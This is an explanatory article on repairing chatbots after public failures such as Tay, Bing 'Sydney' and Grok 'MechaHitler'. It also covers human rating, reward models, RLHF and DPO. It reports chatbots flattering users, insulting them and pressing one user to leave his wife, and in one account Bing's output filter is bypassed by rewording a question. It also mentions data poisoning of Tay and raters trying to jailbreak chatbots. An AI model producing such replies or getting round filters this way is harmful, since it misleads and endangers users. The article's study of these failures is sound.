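# Human rating of chatbot replies as a repair after public failures

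## How do developers repair a chatbot that has misbehaved in public?

Developers can repair a chatbot that has flattered, insulted or endangered people in public use by having human raters grade its replies and then training the model behind it on the grades. The raters follow written rules, and their grades range from replies the developer wants to encourage down to those it finds unacceptable. Companies also do this routinely before release. Such a failure counts as an incident once it has harmed users or drawn public complaint and the developer has had to act.

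Having people rate a chatbot's replies is one of several repairs, and most of the others are quicker. Outsiders learn which repair a developer chose largely from the developer's own statements. Companies tend to write these within days of an embarrassment, and they rarely describe training in them. So the absence of any mention of raters (the people a company pays or recruits to judge replies) is only weak evidence that the company used none.

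### How a chatbot is made

A present-day chatbot starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer trains a model on a very large collection of text, including books, academic papers and social media posts, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since both patterns occur on the web. The model can also learn to produce offensive replies from the text used in pretraining. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, explained in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a model trained on hateful writing at this stage can mimic "the style and substance of the worst offenders on the internet".

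Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies that people or other models have written or chosen. Next, the model produces its own replies, raters grade them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kinds of replies that were graded highly more likely. This second stage is an obvious place for a repair because a low grade can mark something the model already does and should stop doing, while example replies only show it what to do.

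Two further parts, the system prompt and the output filter, sit outside the weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Microsoft calls it the "metaprompt", and a typical line might tell the model to "communicate in the user's language of choice". According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the search chatbot the company launched that February, the model receives the user's message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results together as its input. The output filter is a separate program that checks a reply before it becomes final. When Bing's filters flagged a reply, the system could withhold it, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web search.

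Repairing the prompt or the filter does not change the model's weights, so the tendency that produced the bad reply remains. Messing told Engadget that he would try to prevent hateful replies in post-training, or at least run a hate-speech detector over the output. He said relying on a single line of system prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

### The repairs, from fastest to slowest

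Developers do not publish timetables for repairs, so estimates of how long they take have to come from the few incidents with public dates and, for the slowest repairs, from the amount of work involved.

Developers can delete posts or switch a feature off within hours, but this doesn't change the model, which will respond the same way to the same input when the feature is turned back on. Companies also switch off whole product lines. Cuthbertson (2026) reported in *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children* that ByteDance and Alibaba disabled customised agents and humanlike interactive tools across their apps after Chinese rules on companion chatbots took effect in July 2026.

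Finding the line to change in a system prompt may take a day or more, but the edit itself can take minutes and reaches every new conversation at once. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". This makes the method appealing, but it also means that a careless edit can cause an incident.

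A developer that already runs an output filter can tighten it within hours. A filter for a new kind of fault takes longer, probably days or weeks, because somebody has to collect and label examples of the fault. People may well do the labelling, in which case the repair uses human judgement without training the chatbot itself. This is one reason it can be hard to tell whether developers used human rating.

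A developer can also limit use of the chatbot within days by shortening conversations, requiring a login or an age check, or restricting a feature to paying customers. These limits don't change the model, but fewer people encounter the conditions under which it fails.

A rollback puts an earlier version of the model back into service. It takes hours to days and replaces the current weights with older ones, so it works only if an update caused the fault and a sound older version exists. OpenAI had such a version in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o for excessive flattery, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Microsoft had no earlier public release of its Bing chatbot to return to in February 2023.

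A new round of grading and post-training takes weeks at least, and often months. The developer has to write or revise the rating guide (the rules raters apply), find raters, collect the grades, train the model and check that nothing else has broken. The closest public example of the timing is GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it there on 7 October 2026 and had a terser version that flattered users less ready by 29 October, 22 days later. Infobae's account doesn't make clear whether raters had any part in the revision, so the figure is only a guide to how fast a large developer can produce a revised model.

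Checking a revised model also matters. In OpenAI's tests, the new Luna made more factual errors than the old one on all six measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its length-adjusted score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder HealthBench questions from 27.2 to 22.8. Its score on the company's mental-health test dropped about three points, with a standard error of roughly one. These losses are modest, but they show that accuracy changed along with the tone and length of replies, which OpenAI was adjusting.

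Training a new base model is the slowest repair. The developer must assemble the text, repeat pretraining and then redo the post-training, which takes months or longer. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, looked to this remedy in July 2025. By his own account in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he had already spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt.

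### What developers reached for first

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay predates current methods of building chatbots, and it learned from its users. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020), a case study that relies heavily on press accounts, describes a database that stored every new conversation and a model that kept training on that database. Tay also added phrases to its vocabulary when people used its "repeat after me" feature. According to the case study, nothing checked whether a phrase was suitable before Tay learned it. Users quickly discovered this and supplied racist material. Microsoft took Tay offline after some 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

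Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), instead stresses that the company had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering" and blames a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability it does not name. Both accounts may be right if the filtering covered what Tay posted but not what it learned. While testing fixes on 30 March, the team accidentally put Tay back online, and it repeatedly tweeted the same complaint about users being too fast until Microsoft made the account private. Microsoft had promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, and Rivas and colleagues note that it had not done so by 2020.

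Lee Luda, a chatbot that the Korean company Scatter Lab ran on Facebook Messenger, drew similar complaints at the end of 2020. The AI Incident Database's *Scatter Lab* page dates the incident to 23 December and refers to screenshots in which Luda allegedly used derogatory language about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities. Scatter Lab's first step was also to suspend the service, in January 2021.

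Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot online after it misbehaved in public. The company opened a preview in February 2023, and within days users were publishing conversations with what they called "Sydney", Microsoft's internal codename for the chatbot. Lejeune, Liu and colleagues reproduce several in *RealHarm*, a collection of publicly reported chatbot failures. In one, the chatbot complains to a user that "you have wasted my time and resources, and you have disrespected me". In another, it says it had tried to persuade a man named Kevin to leave his wife because it wanted to be with him. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, wrote that his own encounter had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep, GeekWire reported.

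Microsoft diagnosed the trouble in *The new Bing & Edge*, its post on the first week of the preview. The trouble appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft explained that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the user's tone. The same post reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were thumbs up. Most users never had a long enough conversation to encounter the fault, so their approval gave almost no information about it.

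To repair Bing's chat, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply, and cleared the context after each session. It announced the limits in a second post, its *The new Bing & Edge* update on chat. Bing fed the recent conversation into the model with every new message, so a hostile exchange became text for the model to continue, and clearing the conversation removed that text. Microsoft said the limits would barely affect users, since the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns.

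Microsoft soon raised the cap to six turns and added a switch between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones. By 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), the limit was 20 turns per session and 200 a day. The session limit now exceeded the 15 questions at which Microsoft had found problems. Either something else in the system had improved by then or the company had decided to accept some risk, but its public documents do not make clear which.

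The Bing transcripts also suggest that an output filter can remove a reply without preventing the model from producing a similar one when the question is reworded. One user asked which destructive acts the chatbot's "shadow self" might enjoy. Judging by the user's next message, the chatbot began to answer, but the text then disappeared and left a stock line about not knowing how to discuss the topic. The user asked again, this time as a pure hypothetical, and received a list that included hacking websites and spreading misinformation.

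According to Microsoft's published account, human judgement played a part in measuring Bing's behaviour. Staff adapted expert linguists' guidelines for labelling harmful conversations for use by GPT-4, and refined them until the model's labels agreed to a significant degree with human ones. GPT-4 then served as an automated grader, a model that applies a rating guide in place of a person, and labelled simulated conversations in bulk to measure how well Bing was avoiding harmful content. Microsoft also wrote that the findings of its red team, the testers who try to provoke failures, went into datasets "that Bing uses for improving the system". That could mean training on human judgements or making better filters and tests.

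### Grok and the system prompt

xAI's record with Grok in 2025 is the clearest example of a developer returning to the same quick repair. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, so its failures are unusually visible. In February users found that its instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and wrote that the company had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Czopek lists a further failure from the same month, in which Grok professed scepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

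In a worse incident on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. To find the cause, the team ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. It blamed three passages, which instructed Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these passages together led Grok to echo any extremist material already in a thread. Microsoft had described much the same tendency in Bing two years earlier.

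Within a day, xAI paused Grok's text replies, began deleting posts and announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This sounds like an output filter, although the company did not describe how it worked. It also removed a recently added line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. That line is not one of the three passages in xAI's later explanation, so the public has two overlapping accounts of which words caused the posts.

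The prompt may not have been the only cause. Messing thought a change in training was a more likely cause than one added line, but he spoke before xAI published its fuller explanation and had no access to the system. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". If he was right, the problem lay at least partly in post-training, and having people rate replies would be a natural remedy. xAI said that X's millions of users helped it "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", but it did not mention raters.

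Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, on a schedule set before the incident, and within a week xAI was patching the new model too. Willison (2025) records two faults. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral jokes about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis", and another against trusting outside sources about Grok's own identity, to which it later added the words "even when asked". Repair by prompt tends to proceed this way, with each new line addressing one failure that someone has already seen.

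### Incidents of late 2026

Grok's next large incident began in December 2025, when users gained tools for generating and editing images. Many used them to make sexualised images of real people, including children. In the first recorded repair, some of the features became available only to paying subscribers in January 2026. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, in November 2026. The states allege that the limit failed to stop the harmful images and turned them into a source of revenue, according to News' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* offers some independent support for the first allegation, citing Reuters' finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented. Ofcom, the British regulator, disclosed further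 restrictions on Grok in October.

In the other case, Apple acted first. In November 2026 it removed Talkie, a companion app with about 11 million monthly users, from its App Store worldwide (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Journalists had found the app's characters sending sexual messages to children. Cuthbertson wrote that Talkie's developer, the Shanghai company MiniMax, did not immediately respond to questions, and the company has not announced any repair to the model itself.

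| Incident | First repair | Evidence of human rating in the repair | Did a similar fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Shutdown after about 16 hours | Not disclosed | No relaunch by 2020 |
| Lee Luda, December 2020 | Suspension of the service | Not known | Not known |
| Bing "Sydney", February 2023 | Cap of 5 turns per session | Human labels used to check an automated grader; training on grades not disclosed | Unclear; Microsoft loosened the cap within weeks |
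| Grok on Musk and misinformation, February 2025 | Reversal of a prompt change | Not disclosed | Another prompt change caused an incident in May |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Publication of prompts and review of edits | Not disclosed | Yes, offensive posts in July |
| Grok as "MechaHitler", July 2025 | Pause in replies, deletion of posts, removal of prompt lines | Not disclosed | Yes, in a milder form within a week |
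| Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026 | Restriction of some features to paying users | Not disclosed | Yes, according to Reuters; two US states allege the same |
| Talkie, November 2026 | Removal from the App Store, by Apple | Not disclosed | Too early to tell |

Human rating was not the first repair in any of the table's cases, and the first repairs came so quickly that it could hardly have been. No company in the table has confirmed using it later either. The table cannot give a rate for the industry, because it covers eight notorious cases rather than a representative sample, and six of them come from two developers. OpenAI has been more forthcoming about slower repairs. After reports of users coming to harm in long conversations with ChatGPT, it brought in 170 mental-health professionals, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to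 an end*.

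## How does a rater's grade change what the model says?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she dreamed the winning lottery numbers and will bet her savings on them, and the chatbot calls this a brave decision. The reply is an example of sycophancy, which means putting agreement or flattery ahead of the truth or the user's interest. Training on raters' grades can make such a reply less probable, though raters cannot delete it from the model.

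### From a complaint to a new version

The developer first has to find the faulty reply, through a complaint or by searching the chatbot's traffic. Searching takes effort because serious faults are rare. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain roughly one such message.

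The next step is the rating guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy. OpenAI has outside experts review its definitions before it trains the model. The guide's wording affects which conversations the developer looks for, and so probably how the repaired model behaves. If the guide classifies the lottery reply as encouragement to gamble, the developer will look for more conversations about casinos and betting, rather than the ones about miracle cures and secret surveillance it would look for if the reply were classified as agreement with an unfounded belief.

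The developer then gathers prompts, the messages or conversations the model has to answer. Many can come from real use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI took most of the prompts from customers, used at most 200 from any one customer, and kept the customers in the test set out of the training set. For the first version, raters had to write prompts because customers seldom sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction.

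Raters can also deliberately try to make a chatbot break its rules. DeepMind tested this with Sparrow, a research chatbot that used web search to answer questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave each rater one rule and asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking it. Sparrow was more likely to break a rule when raters targeted it than when they looked for harm in general. The difference was especially clear for the rule against financial advice, which raters looking for general harm seldom thought to test even though their instructions listed it.

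A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so the developer can sample several replies to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine replies at a time. Ranking four replies yields 6 pairs of a better and a worse reply, and ranking nine yields 36, so raters produce many comparisons for the time they spend reading.

After collecting the grades, the developer trains the model on them, tests the new version and releases it if the tests go well. Raters can then grade replies from the new version. This is worth doing because the new version may have faults that the old one never showed, and grades on old replies contain little information about those.

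### What each kind of grade records

A rater could grade the lottery reply in at least four ways.

| Form of grade | Possible verdict on the lottery reply | What the verdict leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered scale | "Unacceptable", the lowest of four steps that start at "encourage" | Which part was at fault, and how far this step lies below the next |
| Choice between two replies | Worse than a reply that merely wishes her luck | Whether either reply is acceptable |
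| Yes or no on a named rule | Yes, it breaks the rule against affirming unfounded beliefs | How serious the breach is, and whether the reply is otherwise any good |
| Rewritten ideal reply | A new text that is kind about the dream and advises her to keep her savings | What was wrong with the original, and which other replies would have done |

VERA-MH, a test developed by the mental-health company Spring Health, uses a published ordered scale to rate how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot notices the risk and whether it guides the user to human care. On each dimension they could choose "Best Practice", a middle rating for conversations that fell short but were unlikely to do harm, or a bottom rating for those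 that could easily do harm. They could also mark a dimension as irrelevant to the conversation. The worst fault sets the rating, so one dangerous remark counts the same as five. The clinicians also filled in a form with 30 specific items, which recovers some of the lost detail and lets a developer trace a bad rating to its cause. The scale measures safety, not effectiveness, as *VERA-MH* (2026) explains, so a top rating does not mean the conversation helped the user.

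A developer has to convert grades on an ordered scale before training on them. Turning the grades into numbers means deciding how much worse "unacceptable" is than the grade above it, which the raters never said. Pairing replies that have different grades avoids that decision, but replies with the same grade can't be paired with each other. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, doesn't use pairs. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each reply, according to *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages.

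Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often compare replies more easily than experts can write good ones. Comparison works poorly when both replies are bad. If one reply calls the lottery plan brave and the other wishes the user luck, the rater has to pick one, and the training data will then contain a "preferred" reply that lets the user lose her savings. DeepMind partly remedied this in Sparrow by letting raters mark every reply in a comparison as poor. Training then pushed the scores of those replies below zero.

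Sparrow is also the best early example of grading by named rules. It had 23, including "Do not make statements which are threatening". DeepMind used about a thousand conversations to compare specific rules with a single general rule against harmful statements. Raters agreed with one another more about the specific rules (0.53 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A model trained to spot violations also did better with specific rules. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only on a general "unsafe" label. But at least 19 of 566 conversations in which raters probed for general harm turned up a kind of harm that no rule covered.

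Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first asked raters whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how somebody might use the reply. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Rules alone would make a poor chatbot because, as Glaese and colleagues point out, one that always says it can't answer is harmless but not very useful. They therefore had raters pick the best reply in some tasks and judge rule-breaking in others. Training on preferences alone made raters like the replies far more, but it also made the chatbot break rules more often. After training on both kinds of grade, their chatbot, Sparrow, broke the rule being tested in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so.

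That average includes some rules on which the training did not help, such as those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. DeepMind had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. It also suspected that many raters in the preference task, who had never worked with the rules, were unknowingly picking replies that broke them, which would have offset some of the effect of the rule ratings.

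None of these forms can capture a fault that exists only across many replies. For example, a chatbot might never say anything sexist but still rarely mention women when users ask about famous scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, training raised the model's bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no lean either way and 1 means the model always favours the stereotype. A rater looking at one conversation at a time could not have seen this small increase.

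A rewritten reply takes the most effort because somebody has to compose it, but it is the only form of grade that can give the model an example it would not have produced itself. The developer can use the rewrite for supervised fine-tuning, or pair it with the bad reply so that the comparison contains at least one acceptable answer.

### From grades to a score

People cannot grade every reply a model produces during training, so the developer usually trains a reward model, a second model that scores any reply. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and trained the rest to output a single number, the reward.

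The raters supplied rankings, though, and no rewards. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$ for a prompt $x$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $r(x,A)$ is the reward for reply $A$, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half.

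Say the reward model gives 1.0 to a candid reply about the lottery and −0.5 to the one that calls the plan brave. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so the model expects about 82 raters in 100 to choose the candid reply. Training then compares such predictions with what raters chose, and adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible on average:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

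Here $y_w$ is the reply the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.20 if the rater picks the candid reply and 1.70 if the rater picks the flattering one. In the second case, training adjusts the two rewards much more strongly to favour the rater's choice.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Two good replies with rewards of 5 and 4 give a preference probability of 0.73, and so do two terrible ones with −4 and −5. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the chatbot that training aims for. A model can learn to avoid an unacceptable reply without an absolute standard of acceptability, provided that raters have compared that reply with something better. If they never have, the data doesn't show how much higher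 an acceptable reply should score.

Reward models often wrongly predict which reply a rater will prefer. The models Ouyang and colleagues built correctly predicted the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70%. Part of the error comes from disagreement between raters, who made the same choice as one another only about 73% of the time.

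### From a score to different replies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't have to grade these answers. For InstructGPT, raters ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and the chatbot was then trained on another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

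In the standard form of RLHF, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the new model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before this stage. The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ means an average) over the prompts and the new model's replies. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ over the new model's replies, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away.

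Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model learned from the old chatbot's replies, so its scores become unreliable for very different ones. And without the penalty, the chatbot could give the same high-scoring reply over and over.

The best possible $\pi$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

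So the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The factor $Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that the probabilities of all replies to the prompt add up to 1.

Suppose the old model gives the lottery reply 2% of the time, and everything else it might say counts as a single alternative with a reward 3 points higher. A gap of 3 corresponds to about 95% of raters choosing the alternative. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the lottery reply against the alternative are multiplied by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so they fall from 2:98 to about 0.1:98.

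| Reward of the bad reply | β | Its probability | Bad replies per million such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 2% | 20,000 |
| 3 below the alternative | 2 | 0.45% | about 4,500 |
| 3 below the alternative | 1 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 3 above the alternative | 1 | 29% | about 290,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula. Training on grades divides the frequency of a bad reply by some factor but never brings it to zero, so a popular chatbot will still produce a few. Doubling $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the old one but leaves more than four times as many bad replies. In the last row, raters prefer flattery or the reward model scores it higher, so the same training makes a rare fault common.

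The formula also explains why developers start with supervised fine-tuning. If the old model would give a reply once in a billion times, a reward 3 points above the rest raises that to only about once in 50 million. Grading can hardly teach the model a reply it almost never gives, but training on example replies first can make it common enough for raters to see and reward.

Actual training only approximates this solution. The chatbot uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that fixes the lottery reply also affects replies to prompts nobody graded. Developers rely on this effect to improve behaviour in general from a few thousand grades, but it can also make the model worse at some tasks. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into this stage.

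Training on human ratings mostly worked for OpenAI. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. When a task supplied all the facts it needed, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. These are OpenAI's own measurements of a 2022 model, and the raters who compared the models were mostly the people whose preferences it was trained on.

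### A shortcut without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims at the same target in a single stage of training. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can turn the formula for the best model around and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for any two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that involves only the chatbot itself:

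$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step depends on how wrong the model still is about the pair. At the start, the new model equals the old one, so both terms are zero and the pair gets a weight of 0.5. Once the terms differ by 1.5 in the right direction, the weight falls to 0.18. A simpler version without these weights could make the model degenerate.

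In experiments on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or outperformed the usual form of RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering in single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable, which are advantages for a developer who needs to repair a fault quickly.

Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs of replies, while RLHF keeps generating new replies and scoring them with a reward model. If the chatbot starts flattering people in a new way halfway through training, the reward model might score those replies low, but basic DPO can't correct them until somebody collects new pairs.

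### Stretching human grades with an automated grader

Unlike reward models, automated graders such as the one Microsoft used to check Bing return the rating guide's own labels, often with a reason, and a developer can change how they grade by rewriting the guide. Companies use them because experts are slow and scarce. A developer checks the grader against a few hundred or a few thousand human grades, and can then use it to grade as many replies as the budget allows.

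OpenAI says it worked with its network of physicians to build automated mental-health tests, much as it had for HealthBench (2025), its public set of health questions. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually open account of how to check an automated grader, including a failed first attempt. Fifteen clinicians and an early grader rated the same 75 simulated conversations, and their ratings matched between 41% and 60% of the time, depending on the dimension. Both chose "Best Practice" 162 times, but in another 143 cases the grader chose it where the clinician saw a missed opportunity or something neutral. A developer who trained a model on that grader's ratings would have rewarded many replies that clinicians thought mediocre.

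For their second study, Bentley and colleagues revised the guide and the grader and trained the clinicians better. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. They were unanimous on about 75% of the 450 ratings and split two to one on nearly all the others. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on the same kind of measure that DeepMind used, and agreement between the grader and the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81.

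The result supports the claim that the grader can stand in for the clinicians on conversations like these, but not that it is better than a clinician. A majority verdict is easier to agree with than a single colleague because it evens out individual mistakes. Spring Health also designed the test and employed the clinicians, and language models played the users.

Studies in other areas of medicine have found similar results, and the wording of the guide seems to matter at least as much as the choice of grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports agreement of 0.86 between an automated grader and the majority of three physicians, over 1,296 judgements. When the researchers compared each physician with a reference based on the other two, the average agreement was 0.81. They warn against treating the grader's higher scores on the use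 of evidence as an advantage, because the physicians often disagreed with each other on that measure. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of health assistants, agreement with experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when the researchers replaced a general set of principles with their own more detailed guide.

A grader with good agreement on a test set can still make many errors in real traffic. In the example above, 1,000 bad replies remain among the million prompts. A grader that is right 95% of the time about good and bad replies alike would catch 950 of the bad ones but also flag 49,950 good ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 of its flags would be correct. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its mental-health work, where catching enough of the rare unsafe conversations means tolerating false alarms. A sensible use of such a grader is to narrow down which replies people read.

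### Grades that train and grades that approve

A developer can also collect grades only to decide whether to release a finished version. These grades don't change the model's weights. They can lead the developer to hold back a bad version, but repairing it takes another round of training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company evaluates ChatGPT's replies during training and before release. During reinforcement learning, it scores replies on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. Before release, the company runs the candidate through fixed test sets, has experienced staff talk to it at length, and applies safety tests that can block the launch. It then gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down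 ratings and usage with those of everyone else.

Automated graders approve some replies. In an addendum to its description of GPT-5, OpenAI used them to compare the August and October 2025 versions on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering harmful requests. The share of replies about non-violent crime that the graders did not find unsafe rose from 92.6% in August to 95.7% in October. Approval can also be used to check for side effects. When OpenAI added safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time, it checked everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

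An approval test is most useful if it can catch problems that the training grades missed. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on, and repeated some comparisons with raters who had played no part in training. They also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers "really care about". The test could therefore have revealed harm done by the training grades.

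OpenAI's checks on the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 lacked some of this independence. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, and these ratings also counted in the trial with users before release. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but their impressions were the only grounds for holding the update back, and OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for holding a release back, even when test results look good.

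## Who grades the replies, by what rules, and how far do they agree?

Most people who grade chatbot replies work for outsourcing firms or as freelancers, not for the company that makes the chatbot. They are often bound by confidentiality clauses, so outsiders learn about them mostly from journalists, unions and labour complaints. Workers with a grievance are more likely to talk, so these accounts may make the work look worse than it is on average.

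### Google's contract raters

The best-documented raters work on Google's models for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) follows Ricardo Levario, a former elementary school worker who joined in May 2023 as one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters". He graded and rewrote replies, and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. The group had grown to around 1,800 people by early 2025, according to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025), but layoffs had reduced it to about 1,400 by May. More than 200 further contractors lost their jobs that August, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, which relays a WIRED report, while AFP reports almost 250 layoffs in September. Google doesn't publish a total for all its contractors, but a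 union organiser told Fraizer that it might be as high as 12,000 people at seven to ten firms.

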